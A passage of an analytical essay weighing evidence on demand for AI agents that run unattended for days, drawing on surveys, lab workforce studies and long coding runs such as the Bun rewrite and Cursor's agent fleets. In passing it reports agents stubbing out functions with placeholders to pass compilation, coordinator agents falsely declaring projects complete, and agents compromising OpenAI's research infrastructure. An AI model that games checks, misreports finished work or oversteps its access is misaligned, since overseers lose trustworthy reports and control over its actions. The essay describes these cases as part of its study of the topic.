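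Having to review AI's work made AI less profitable for most of these companies, but it rarely cancelled out the whole benefit. According to Inc. Russia, 55% of the uses increased the amount or quality of work, while 19% had no tangible effect so far. That 19% is made up of 5% (about 15 uses) where review took up the time saved, 6% where another stage of the work held things up, and 8% where the result was unclear.

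Companies that complain about reviewing AI output may still want to keep reviewing it. A law firm that struggles to read 40 AI-drafted contracts a day might want fewer errors, shorter drafts or a summary of the unusual clauses. Each of these would help the partners read faster without requiring the firm to send out contracts that nobody has read.

The choice of companies also affects the results. All 58 were Anthropic customers, and TechRadar's *The underlying approach was to shift people's jobs toward the tasks* points out that the study left out firms that had tried Claude and dropped it. For some of those firms, the burden of review may have outweighed the savings from Claude, in which case 5% is too low for companies in general. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports a shortage of human attention among Anthropic's own staff as well.

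### Managers and reviewers may disagree

Managers may want fewer checks while the employees who do the checking want to keep them, but surveys treat a company as a single buyer. At one company in the interviews, managers expected AI to eliminate 90% of the hiring they had planned for processing applications. Inc. Russia reports that after the automation, employees needed only two minutes to check an application but kept spending more than ten. At that pace they could check fewer than six an hour instead of 30, so much of the expected saving depended on how carefully they chose to read.

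Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds* describes a company that tried to double the output of its expert reviewers with an automated approval process. The reviewers resisted, and managers considered offering them gift cards to comply. At another company, managers abandoned an agent already in use because staff resisted it.

The reviewers may be protecting their jobs, or they may know about errors that managers don't see. Companies usually need their experts' help to build a reliable automated system, and one interviewee compared giving that help to digging your own grave, according to Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026). So some of these companies have latent demand for less supervised work, at least among their managers. But the managers at the first company still planned for a person to spend two minutes on every application.

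The interviews also show that companies want AI to do work they would otherwise hire people for. Qubit reports that about two-thirds of the firms were hiring fewer people than they would have without AI, and one interviewee said their company was buying tokens instead of hiring. Six startups built around AI estimated that they would need, on average, four times as many employees without it. TechRadar reports that only 11% of organisations reduced hiring, perhaps because that figure is a share of the uses rather than of the firms.

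However, an agent could replace a full-time receptionist without ever spending an hour on one task. One dental office in the study has an AI agent answer late-night calls that used to go to voicemail. The office evidently wants this work done unsupervised, since nobody is there to approve what the agent tells patients, but each call presumably lasts a few minutes.

Companies may need to change how they work before they can use longer agent runs. Under30CEO reports that the most valuable uses almost always required new processes, roles or reporting lines. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that organisations adapt slowly, so better models alone may not quickly turn latent demand into purchases.

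### Large firms are expanding their use of agents

McKinsey's annual survey covers many more companies in much less detail. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,719 responses from May and June. Among respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents (the stage after experiments and pilots) in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%.

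A large company can count towards the 40% even if most of its departments don't use agents at scale. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that 12% of all respondents are scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management, 10% in software engineering and only 3% in manufacturing. The shares for all eleven functions add up to 84%, and about 29% of respondents from large and small organisations combined report scaling agents somewhere. Organisations that are scaling agents therefore do so in roughly three functions on average (84 divided by 29).

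The growth at large firms has not yet visibly raised reported profits. Thirty-seven percent of respondents attributed some of their organisation's EBIT (earnings before interest and taxes) to AI, about the same as the year before. This is weak evidence against demand for agents, because the question covers every kind of AI and profits may follow investment by several years. However, 80% of individuals said AI had made them more productive.

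Another result suggests that current use understates demand. Thirty-two percent of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying some software product or feature because it could build its own with coding agents. That shows demand for finished programs, but Tinkoff and colleagues don't report how long the agents worked or how often the programmers checked them.

Cost also limits use. One respondent in five said that operating costs had constrained their organisation's use of AI, and about one in ten said this of agents. The constraint on coding agents was about three times as common among "high performers", the 6% of respondents who attribute at least 5% of EBIT to AI and describe its value as significant. Some of the most successful users would apparently buy more at a lower price, though they could spend the savings on many short runs rather than a few long ones.

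### What counts as an agent

Adoption figures depend heavily on what a survey counts as an agent and how much use it requires. Anthropic and the research firm Material surveyed more than 500 technical leaders in late 2025 for *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*. The report gives a far higher adoption figure for coding agents than McKinsey's survey does, even though McKinsey ran its survey about half a year later, when use should have been higher.

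| Survey | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, technical leaders | Deploying coding agents for production code | 86% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues, large organisations | Scaling coding agents | 31% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues, all respondents | Scaling coding agents | about 20% |
| IDM, from the same McKinsey survey | Scaling AI agents in software engineering | 10% |

The gap between 86% and 20% could have several causes. A company where one team uses a coding agent for a live product can report that it deploys coding agents, even if it isn't scaling them. Technical leaders are also more likely than a cross-section of employees to work at companies that write software, and to know which tools the programmers use. Anthropic sells coding agents, so it benefits from a high figure, but the two surveys could differ this much even if everyone answered accurately.

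Surveys also differ on financial results. In Anthropic's survey, 80% reported returns from their agents, while in McKinsey's, 37% reported any effect on EBIT. If an agent saves a team 20 hours a month, its manager can reasonably report a return while the finance director sees no change in the company's profit.

The difference between the last two rows of the table is harder to explain, because both come from the same survey and a coding agent used for software engineering would seem to belong in both. McKinsey's question about business functions defined agents as systems "capable of autonomously planning and executing multiple steps in a workflow", and some respondents may have thought their coding tools didn't meet this description. McKinsey also asked that question only of people whose organisations regularly use AI in the function concerned, and counted everyone else as not scaling agents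 there.

Read literally, McKinsey's definition could exclude most of the systems whose builders Pan and colleagues interviewed, because developers had planned the main steps themselves. The insurance agent carries out several steps of a workflow, but it doesn't choose them. Survey respondents could reasonably disagree about whether it is an agent or an ordinary program that uses an AI model.

The definition also doesn't specify how long agents run or how closely people supervise them. A company might have a chatbot that looks up holiday policy, 40 programmers who use a coding agent, and a fixed system for processing insurance claims. It would be using agents under almost any definition, and might be scaling them under McKinsey's. If nobody there has ever left an agent alone for more than an hour, the company has revealed no demand for multi-day runs, yet its answers could be identical to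 Monks's.

### Questions about supervision

Surveys about human control come closer to measuring demand for multi-day agents, but they still don't ask how long the agents work. The Stack Overflow survey mentioned earlier asked how often people let agents run entirely on autopilot. Someone who answered "sometimes" could have meant a five-minute repair or a whole weekend of work. A more useful survey would ask for the longest run in the past month that nobody checked before delivery, what it cost, and whether the buyer could have had the same work done with checkpoints.

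McKinsey asked whether organisations had decided how and when a person needs to check a model's outputs. High performers were more likely than others to have done so, and more than three times as likely to be scaling agents in most business functions. Heavy use of agents and clear rules for human review therefore tend to go together. The result suggests that high performers choose where to check. It doesn't show that they check more, because a company could answer yes after deciding that most outputs need no review.

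Glean, which sells workplace AI software, reports in its AI Index that people who see gains in both productivity and quality from AI spend 40% of their time "botsitting" (roughly, minding AI tools), compared with 33% for those who see little gain. Close supervision may produce the better results, or people who get more out of AI may give it more work and so have more to supervise. If supervision is the cause, an agent that ran for days without it would remove part of what makes these users successful.

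## AI developers as users of their own agents

The companies that make AI agents are also among their heaviest users. In mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of computing a day through coding agents, at the prices outside customers pay. That is about 46 times the average of $13 per active day that Anthropic reports for Claude Code developers at large companies. AI developers should therefore be the group most likely to have found a use for agents that work alone for days.

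### Why their own demand matters

An AI developer that wants longer runs from its own agents can train its next model for them, whereas an outside customer can ask for them or change vendors. The developer's own needs can therefore influence training without any sale, and it may later sell the same model to customers who never asked for long runs.

Developers also pay less to run their own agents than outside buyers do, because they pay for the computation but not the seller's profit margin. If computation costs 40 cents per dollar of the list price, a day of agent work priced at $600 costs OpenAI $240. The true cost is higher when chips are scarce, because the same chips could serve paying customers or train a new model. Still, a weekend run that is too expensive for an outside firm may be worthwhile for the developer.

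An AI developer's engineers can try a half-built agent on code they know well, long before anyone has written the contracts and built the access controls that a customer would want.

Some AI research also takes days, whether a person or an agent does it. A training run might last five days, and someone has to notice if it fails overnight. An agent that checks the run every ten minutes is useful because it keeps checking for days, although, like the stock-keeping agent, it does very little computation. Much of the other work is shorter. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) that many of an AI researcher's tasks, such as cleaning data and launching experiments, take a person a few hours.

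### Agent hours at Anthropic

The October 2026 study of Anthropic's workforce by Wilmers and colleagues counts the hours of interactive agents, which work in sessions that an employee directs, and autonomous agents, which run without that direction. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* quotes the study's finding that in March 2026 the two kinds together worked more hours than the employees for the first time. By August, the interactive agents alone were working six times as many hours as the people directing them. In the research organisations the ratio was 19 to one, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*.

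Long runs alone can't explain these ratios. There are 168 hours in a week, so one agent that never stopped would work only 4.2 times as long as an employee with a 40-hour week. A ratio of six requires at least two agents per person running at once for part of the week, and a ratio of 19 requires at least five. Enough short runs could also produce these ratios. But the August ratios leave out the autonomous agents, which are the most likely to work through a weekend.

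Financial Express reports that researchers followed 192 engineers who adopted coding agents and 74 who didn't, and that the adopters' code output rose sharply. Engineers choose whether to adopt agents, so some of the difference may come from the people or their projects. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* also notes the study's caveat that more code isn't necessarily better code.

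### Agents that wait for people

*‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents in Claude sessions at Anthropic spent 80% of the elapsed time waiting for a person. The agents' runs could have been almost any length. An agent is idle 80% of the time if it works for 45 seconds and then waits three minutes, or if it works for 12 hours, finishes on Saturday morning and waits until Monday morning.

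The meaning of the six-to-one ratio also depends on whether the agents' hours include waiting. If they include only active work, the agents' sessions were open for 30 hours for every hour an employee worked, equivalent to about seven sessions per person running around the clock. If they include waiting, the agents were active for only 1.2 hours per employee hour.

This figure is some of the best support for Gwern's argument about human bottlenecks. By Amdahl's law, if people account for 80% of a session's time, even infinitely fast agents would make it at most 1.25 times as fast, while eliminating the waits for people would make it five times as fast. Anthropic applies the same law to its own work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the constraint there as Claude wrote more of the code.

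But some of the waiting may not delay any work, because the agent may have finished its job or its user may be busy with something more urgent. An idle agent uses almost no computing power, so the company loses little by leaving it open. Idle time alone therefore doesn't show that the company wants its agents to do more. Hochstein (2026) observes in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

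The employees' own efforts to reduce interruptions are better evidence of demand. Setting up, directing and monitoring agents, which the study calls "meta-work", rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. This is a share of sessions, although Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which relays the Guardian's coverage, describes it as a share of employees' time. Hochstein's examples include an agent that sorts requests from other agents, an agent that reviews another agent's output, and specifications that employees write for runs with several agents. People who build such systems want more work from agents for each hour of their own attention.

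AI developers may still want to make decisions themselves. One engineer complained that agents ask for help with trivial problems as urgently as they do in a real emergency. An agent that sorted the requests by urgency would solve that problem and still leave the emergencies to the engineer.

Employees already supervise some of their agents' work only lightly. The study estimates how long employees would need to read everything their agents write in a week, at 250 words a minute. Hochstein reports 12 hours for marketing and communications staff, 26 for legal and policy staff, and 424 for engineers and researchers. An engineer who set aside ten hours a week would read about 2% of the output. Much of the rest may be intermediate steps that nobody needs to read if the final program passes its tests, but a person clearly doesn't see everything in an interactive session.

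At Anthropic, junior employees' share of technical hires has fallen from 27% to 9% since early 2025, while managers increasingly look for judgment and autonomy in applicants. Hochstein infers that the company trusts agents with the well-defined tasks it used to give juniors, but does not yet trust them to work as independently as a senior engineer. If he is right, Anthropic mostly uses agents to replace people whose work it would have checked anyway.

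### Research that Claude "leads"

Anthropic's September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and people still supervise the work. The share of work at level 5, a higher level of automation on Anthropic's scale, is 0%.

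A developer can raise the share of work that Claude leads without lengthening any run. If a project consists of 50 two-hour jobs and Claude decides how to do each one, Claude might count as leading most of the project even though no run lasts a whole day.

Commenting on the same chart, Narayanan says that delegating a task is different from automating it, and that automating every task would still not automate the whole process. He expects AI to take over whatever people understand well enough to specify, leaving them the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to formalise. For example, someone has to decide whether a disappointing experiment deserves a second attempt with different data. An agent left alone for a week would have to make many such decisions itself, whereas a researcher can make them if the agent stops after each task.

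When Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, most said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work. The later figure of 26% doesn't show that full delegation has grown, because it covers work that people still supervise.

Anthropic's September figures also include about 30,000 agents working at a time on one platform. That count doesn't measure how long each agent works, because a company could keep 30,000 agents working by starting either 625 runs of 48 hours or 2.4 million turns of 45 seconds every hour.

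### OpenAI's researchers

OpenAI's agents passed its researchers in total working time in June 2026, three months after Anthropic's agents passed theirs. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday, counting a workday as eight hours. For each researcher, that could mean one agent working about three-quarters of the week, or three agents working only while the researcher does. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* supports the second explanation, in which people decide what needs doing and several agents take on bounded parts of it.

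In OpenAI's own breakdown of the work, high-level planning remained a very small share of the text its coding agents produced between January and August, while technical help and experiment monitoring grew noticeably. Some agents may well monitor an experiment for days, but they would be idle for most of that time.

In September OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over the six months before the announcement, researchers intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person only four to eight hours. If the agent worked five times as fast as a person, it would finish such a task in 48 to 96 minutes, so many researchers would have intervened within an hour or two.

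Somewhat under half of those successes involved no intervention. That is impressive, but because it is a share of successes only, it doesn't show how often an agent would succeed if the researcher left it alone. OpenAI also excluded tasks whose outcome its AI classifier couldn't determine, and these probably include many of the vaguer tasks.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam reads OpenAI's data as showing that the 80% horizon on real research tasks stayed near 15 minutes. OpenAI reports that success rates generally rose between January and July across several levels of difficulty. Both can be true, because agents could go from 30% to 50% success on four-hour tasks without reaching 80% on anything longer than before. In his November article, which uses data up to October, Naam finds that the horizon grew, but far more slowly than benchmark-based forecasts predicted.

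Researchers have good reason to closely supervise an agent that completes 15-minute tasks only 80% of the time. If the risk of failure is constant, the agent would complete only about one six-hour task in 200. If the risk falls during a task in the way Ord now thinks likely, it would complete about 22%. In either case, the frequent interventions seem a sensible response to the agent's unreliability, and we can't infer from them that researchers would object to a reliable agent working alone.

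### What outsiders have checked

Except for Naam's calculations, all these figures are self-reported by companies that sell the agents. Anthropic published its employment study shortly before an expected stock market listing, and Bot Mutiny reports that researchers quoted in the Guardian questioned its motives and framing. A company in that position benefits from showing that agents do a lot of work. The 80% waiting time is less flattering, so this concern probably applies to it less, although it also supports the message that Claude is faster than its users.

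*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes how Cotra's colleagues at METR, an outside organization, got deep access to Anthropic to investigate the wider claim that agents speed up research. METR's central estimate is that AI capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI's work on AI research, though Anthropic redacted parts of the report. The finding makes it more credible that the agents are useful, but it doesn't confirm the counts of hours, the waiting time or the share of work that Claude leads. A company could also double its pace using only short runs.

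### Does internal demand reward persistence?

AI developers may have more to gain than other businesses from removing human checkpoints. A bookkeeping firm that removes one gets its accounts a day earlier, whereas an AI developer may get its next model sooner, and that model can speed up development of the one after it. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input or supervision. This target is better evidence of demand than a product launch because OpenAI intends to use the system itself, although it says the system would still work under human supervision.

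If developers pursue such targets, weak outside demand will do little to stop them from training models for persistence. Customers who want ten-minute runs would buy models trained to work for a week. This seems to be the best reply to the argument that short turns in the usage logs show the commercial pressure is harmless.

Current use at Anthropic is limited evidence of demand for multi-day agents. Anthropic's employees have generous access to the newest models and can change the agents to suit them. They may even use agents more than they would choose to, since one told researchers of an "eternal pressure" to "use Claude for everything". Yet the interactive agents mostly wait for people, and the ratios of agent hours to human hours could come entirely from agents working in parallel. The same researchers caution that much of what Anthropic does can't be copied across the economy, so ordinary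 companies may be even slower to let agents work unattended.

AI developers clearly want more work for each hour of human attention. Longer runs would provide that, but so would running more agents in parallel or improving automatic checks, and only longer runs require an agent to work for days. The most informative evidence would be the share of autonomous agents' hours that came from runs longer than a day, if a developer published it.

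Developers also suffer some of the harm when agents go too far. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the service on which it trained models, restored it with tighter restrictions, and paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Few outside customers would lose that much from one agent's overreach. OpenAI responded by strengthening isolation and monitoring and by requiring more evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. Isolation and monitoring let a developer keep using very persistent agents within tighter limits, but the evidence requirement could change which models it keeps.

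## Runs that lasted days, and how they were organised

Company-wide totals of agent hours, like those Anthropic publishes about its own staff, don't show whether any single job ran for days. A few engineers have described jobs that did. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) gives the most detailed account. In May 2026, Sumner had agents translate Bun, a program he wrote to run JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an experiment at Anthropic in which agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions for a processor. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes Cursor's own experiments, and Cursor's *Expanding our long-running agents research preview* (2026) describes runs by its customers.

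| Project | Duration | Reported cost | Human role once work began | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monks, mostly its own software | 36–48 hours | — | Staff write the requirements beforehand | No mistakes, according to ter Haar |
| Bun, from Zig to Rust | 11 days | about $165,000 | One engineer read output and changed the agents' instructions | In use, with 19 known regressions, since fixed |
| C compiler | 2 weeks | just under $20,000 | One researcher added tests as faults appeared | Builds Linux, with some help from an existing compiler |
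| Cursor's web browser | about a week | — | None during the run | Proof of concept |
| Cursor's editor, moved to a new interface library | over 3 weeks | — | — | Passed early checks, still needed careful review |
| Cursor customers' projects | 25–52 hours | — | Approved a plan at the start | Large changes, many accepted with little further work |

Monks and Cursor's customers are the only outside buyers in the table. The $165,000 for Bun is the value of the tokens at list prices. No customer agreed to pay that amount, because Anthropic has owned Bun since December 2025.

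### Translating Bun

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. Other agents worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. After a trial on three files, Sumner set the agents to work on all 1,448.

He used about 50 "workflows" in Claude Code, which were programs that repeatedly took a task from a list and gave it to an agent. Two or more other agents, working in separate contexts, then looked for reasons the change was wrong, and another agent applied the corrections. At the peak, 64 agents worked at once. The original program had 535,496 lines, or about 370 per file, so even in an 11-day run a typical agent had a small job. With one writer, two reviewers and one fixer for each file, the translation stage alone would have needed nearly 5,800 assignments.

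The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* puts that stage at about two days. Nothing compiled at the end of it. The agents then worked through some 16,000 Rust compiler errors, followed by the failing tests. Bun's existing test suite makes over a million checks and doesn't depend on the language Bun is written in, so the new version could be tested by the same standard as the old one.

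Sumner monitored the workflows for most of the 11 days. When he saw a fault, he usually changed the process instead of the code. This let one engineer supervise 64 agents, because a single instruction corrected all of them. Early on, several agents shared a folder and disrupted one another's unfinished work, so he banned the commands responsible. Later, agents told to make the code compile began replacing difficult functions with empty placeholders. Sumner instructed the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the placeholders stopped within a few hours.

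The tests evidently missed the 19 regressions, since the whole suite passed before Sumner accepted the new version. In one case, a line of code looked almost identical in both languages, but Rust omits it from the version users receive, so the fault didn't appear in the version programmers use for testing. Sumner says Claude Code has run on the Rust version since June. Willison (2026) supports this claim, having found an unreleased Bun version number in his own copy of Claude Code.

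Sumner thinks the same work would have taken three engineers about a year. But he says Bun would never have spent that year on it, and would realistically have kept fixing crashes one at a time. If he is right, cheap multi-day runs can create demand without replacing anyone's labour. Studies of which existing jobs agents could take over would miss this demand.

### A compiler, a browser and some paying customers

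Carlini's arrangement was much simpler. A short script ran Claude in a loop, restarting it with the same instructions whenever it finished. Sixteen copies of this loop ran in parallel. Each agent claimed a task by writing a small file with the task's name, did the work, merged its changes with the other agents' changes, and deleted the file. Each new session had no memory of earlier ones beyond the code and notes they had left. The project used nearly 2,000 sessions in two weeks, so the average session lasted less than three hours even if all 16 agents worked around the clock.

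Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests. He wanted them to be nearly perfect, because otherwise Claude would solve the wrong problem. Near the end, new features often broke old ones, so he built an automatic test pipeline to prevent this. Although no person approved individual changes, he watched for mistakes and changed the environment during the run.

The compiler can build Linux for three types of processor, but for one of them it hands part of the job to GCC, an established compiler. The programs it produces run slower than those GCC produces with all optimisation switched off. Carlini tried hard to remove several limitations and mostly failed. Chris Lattner, who has built several well-known compilers, reviewed the compiler. According to Willison's (2026) summary, he was generally impressed and concluded that design and stewardship matter more as AI automates the writing of code.

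Cursor's browser run needed no intervention once it began, but Lin's team rewrote the instructions between runs. Lin blames the specification for an early version whose structure could never have grown into a full browser. In a later post, *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin admits that the browser "fell far short of polished software".

The customers' runs are more relevant to demand. In February 2026 Cursor opened its long-running agents to subscribers on its Ultra, Teams and Enterprise plans, after a preview in which runs commonly lasted more than a day. Examples include a mobile app based on an existing web app (30 hours) and a chat platform built into an open-source tool (36 hours). The agent proposes a plan and waits for approval before it starts, but the customer can then leave it alone until it delivers the work.

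These customers wanted the results, and at least one had a real deadline in mind. That engineer had planned a quarter for a project and finished it in a couple of days. Another customer said the tool suited work where he was curious whether something was possible, which is a weaker sign that he would keep paying. Cursor reports that customers accepted these agents' changes about as often as those of its other agents, although the changes were much larger. But Cursor chose the testimonials, and the customers chose which jobs to try. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* says agent fleets have since become part of Cursor's core product. That shows Cursor's confidence in them, but it is weak evidence of demand for multi-day runs, because a developer can use a fleet for ten minutes at a time.

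### Work that comes with an answer key

All the well-documented cases are software projects with written instructions and automatic checks. Most also had something to copy: Bun's agents had the old program, Carlini's had GCC, and a Cursor customer's had a finished web app. Even the browser project had published standards to follow. The two largest conversions in the table are close to translation between programming languages, the kind of work where long unsupervised runs seemed most likely to appear first.

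A comparison with GCC also got the compiler project moving again when it stalled. While hundreds of independent tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. But building Linux was a single task, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini then had GCC compile most of the Linux files and Claude's compiler compile a random selection of the rest. If the result failed, the bug had to involve the files Claude's compiler had handled, so different agents could work on different bugs.

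Monks had a different experience with creative work. Digiday reports that Monks's agents can produce 50 acceptable ideas in ten minutes. When marketers ask for bolder ideas, they get another 50, of which perhaps five are good, and finding those five can take more time than they are worth. Ter Haar also says that agents working nonstop have cut two-week planning cycles to two days, and that Monks is discussing whether to slow its staff down so that they still argue with the agents' proposals. So a firm that already buys multi-day runs may not want them for all its work.

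Demand for conversions may also be occasional. A company translates its main program into a new language once in a decade, if ever, so a successful 11-day run doesn't mean the same buyer will want another next month. Routine maintenance recurs, but it is mostly small jobs.

### One agent with many contexts

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. An agent that works for days will fill this window many times, and the simplest way to continue is to have it summarise:

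1. The agent works until the window is nearly full.
2. It writes a summary of what it has done and what remains, and saves important facts in files.
3. A new context starts with the original instructions and the summary.
4. The agent reads its notes and carries on.

A summary can leave out something that matters later. If each summary has a 2% chance of dropping a particular requirement, that requirement has only a 36% chance of surviving 50 summaries, unless the agent goes back to the original instructions. Lin found it better to have agents frequently rewrite their notes than add to them, and also reminded them to check whether they were still on course.

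Even so, single agents struggled with the browser. The first one lost track of its work, got stuck on details and declared success far too early. Lin thinks a lone agent drifts because it has to remember at once the overall goal, its place in the plan and the details of the current step. Those attempts used models from late 2025, and newer ones may do better. Cursor has also trained its own model, Composer, to keep going for longer. It made summarising part of the training, so Composer can learn from runs much longer than its context window.

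However, none of the multi-day cases in the table clearly relied on a single agent. Monks's agents divide the work among themselves, and even the "long-running agent" that Cursor offers customers uses several agents that check one another's work.

### A planner with short-lived workers

Cursor reached its fleet design after several failures. It first gave all agents equal status and a shared file for claiming tasks. Agents held their claims too long or failed to release them, and 20 agents did only as much work as two or three. They also avoided difficult tasks. Carlini's agents also had equal status and claimed tasks similarly, but they could choose from a long list of separate failing tests. A browser needed more decisions about how its parts should fit together.

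Cursor then put one agent in charge of everything. That agent sometimes went to sleep, stopped giving out work, or claimed that the project was complete. Lin concluded that it had too many roles. The design that ran for a week separates them:

1. A root planner reads the instructions and the current code, and breaks the goal into specific tasks. It writes no code itself.
2. If part of the project is large, the planner creates a subplanner that owns only that part and can divide it further.
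3. A worker takes one task and completes it on its own copy of the code, without talking to other workers or knowing about the larger project.
4. The worker sends back a report with its changes, including any doubts and unexpected findings.
5. The planner reads the report and decides what to do next.

At first, one agent inspected and combined all the workers' changes, but hundreds of workers had to wait for it, so Cursor removed it. Cursor instead accepted a small, steady number of errors that other agents would soon fix. In later versions, it added several kinds of reviewer. Some see everything the worker did and others see only the finished code, so one reviewer may catch what another misses.

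### An agent that mostly sleeps

Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) explains how to wake an always-on agent reliably. An email, a timer or a message from another program puts an event in an inbox. A background program picks up the event and starts a session. The agent does the task, saves a record of what happened and goes back to sleep. The inbox keeps events that arrive together from starting competing runs, and keeps events from being lost if the system crashes.

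A technique called *durable execution* protects work in progress. As Prakash explains, the system records the result of every step that interacts with the outside world. After a failure, the program runs again from the beginning but skips the steps that already have a recorded result. If the server restarts after the stock-keeping agent has collected its quotes and obtained the manager's approval, the agent reads both results from the record and places the order without asking the suppliers or the manager again.

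If the supplier receives the order but the server crashes before recording it, the restarted program may still order the same parts twice. One solution is to attach a unique number to each order so that the supplier's system can reject a duplicate. Cloudflare offers a similar safeguard for jobs that another program may submit more than once. Saved results can also go out of date. If the supplier raises the price after the manager has approved it, the saved approval doesn't cover the new price.

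Cloudflare illustrates the economics with 10,000 agents that are each active 1% of the time, so only about 100 are awake at any moment and the rest use no computing power. One per cent of a day is 14.4 minutes, so an agent that woke every half hour could work for 18 seconds each time. For operations that take hours or days, Cloudflare advises programmers to start the job elsewhere, let the agent sleep, and wake it when the job finishes. An always-on agent built this way needs reliable storage and timers, but little ability to work for long stretches.

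### How single agents and fleets compare

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using the same tools and computing budget. Errors grew 17.2-fold by the final output when agents worked independently and nobody checked their results, and 4.4-fold when a central coordinator checked the work. Teams did best in financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, and a coordinated team there did 80.8% better than one agent. All the teams did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%, on a planning game in which every step depends on earlier ones.

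Agents in a team have to compress what they know into messages, and on a fixed budget those messages leave less computation for the task. Kim and colleagues found that extra agents tended to make results worse when a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. Fleets may dominate multi-day work now because no single agent can do it, so buyers may return to single agents as models improve. However, the finding comes from short benchmark tasks, and the statistical model behind it explains only about 37% of the variation in performance.

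Other comparisons also found no general advantage for fleets. *Do More Agents Help?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1, now an old model, in seven arrangements on ten benchmarks and found gains on some tasks and losses on others. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found that single agents did better when both sides could use the same number of thinking tokens. But a buyer with an 11-day project may not have a fixed budget. Cursor began using fleets to find out whether ten times the computing would produce ten times the useful work, which equal-budget tests don't measure.

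Whether several agents finish faster than one depends on whether they work at the same time. According to Doubleword's *The swarm that designs itself*, the Chinese developer Moonshot reported that a fleet running its Kimi K2.5 model finished 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. Both companies have a commercial interest in such results. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) tested five software tasks and found that additional agents generally increased delay and energy use, and clearly improved accuracy only in finding security flaws. These tasks were much smaller than rewriting a whole program.

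Better coordination can matter more than the number of agents. In July 2026 Cursor asked an old and a new version of its agent fleet to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. With the same model, the old fleet produced more than 70,000 conflicting edits in under two hours, while the new one produced fewer than 1,000 in four hours. Lin reports that every configuration of the new fleet eventually passed every test in a suite the agents had never been told about.

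The new fleet's work cost between $1,339 and $10,565, depending on the models. The cheapest arrangement used an expensive model as the planner and a cheap one for the workers, which together cost $411. When the same frontier model did both jobs, the workers alone cost $9,373. The experiment compared fleets only with other fleets, so it doesn't show whether a single agent would have been better value.

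How easy a run is to review depends largely on how much code a person has to read. A 52-hour run by one of Cursor's customers produced a change of 151,000 lines. At an illustrative 500 lines an hour, reading it all would take about 300 hours, nearly six times as long as the run. A well-organised fleet can leave less code to read. With one pair of models, the old fleet needed 64,305 lines to pass the SQLite tests and the new one needed 9,908. Fleets also leave a record of many small tasks, which a reviewer can sample. Sumner reviewed the Bun translation partly by reading code and partly by checking that the reviewing agents were catching real faults.

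### Where the persistence is

The compiler project ran for two weeks, though no single agent pursued the goal for that long. The goal was in a file of instructions, the unfinished work was recorded in the tests and notes, and a script restarted Claude indefinitely. Carlini built the script because Claude, left to itself, eventually stops and waits for a person. For Bun, the workflow programs did the same job, and Sumner kept the work going whenever a workflow went wrong. The stock-keeping agent keeps going mostly because of a database and a timer.

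For Cursor's browser, by contrast, an AI planner kept track of the whole goal. The planner's cost matters if fleets are meant to reduce the pressure for persistent models. In the cheapest SQLite arrangement, the planner used a small fraction of the tokens but accounted for about two-thirds of the bill. Buyers may need only a few agents that can keep track of a large goal, but still pay developers well for them. Moonshot also focused on the coordinator, training it and leaving the fleet's workers unchanged.

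One can also reply that it matters little which part of the fleet holds the goal. The Bun fleet as a whole pursued one target for 11 days, which counts as wanting in Soares's sense. On this view, the fleet can have a goal whether or not any one worker persisted, just as a company can have a ten-year plan even though its employees go home every evening.

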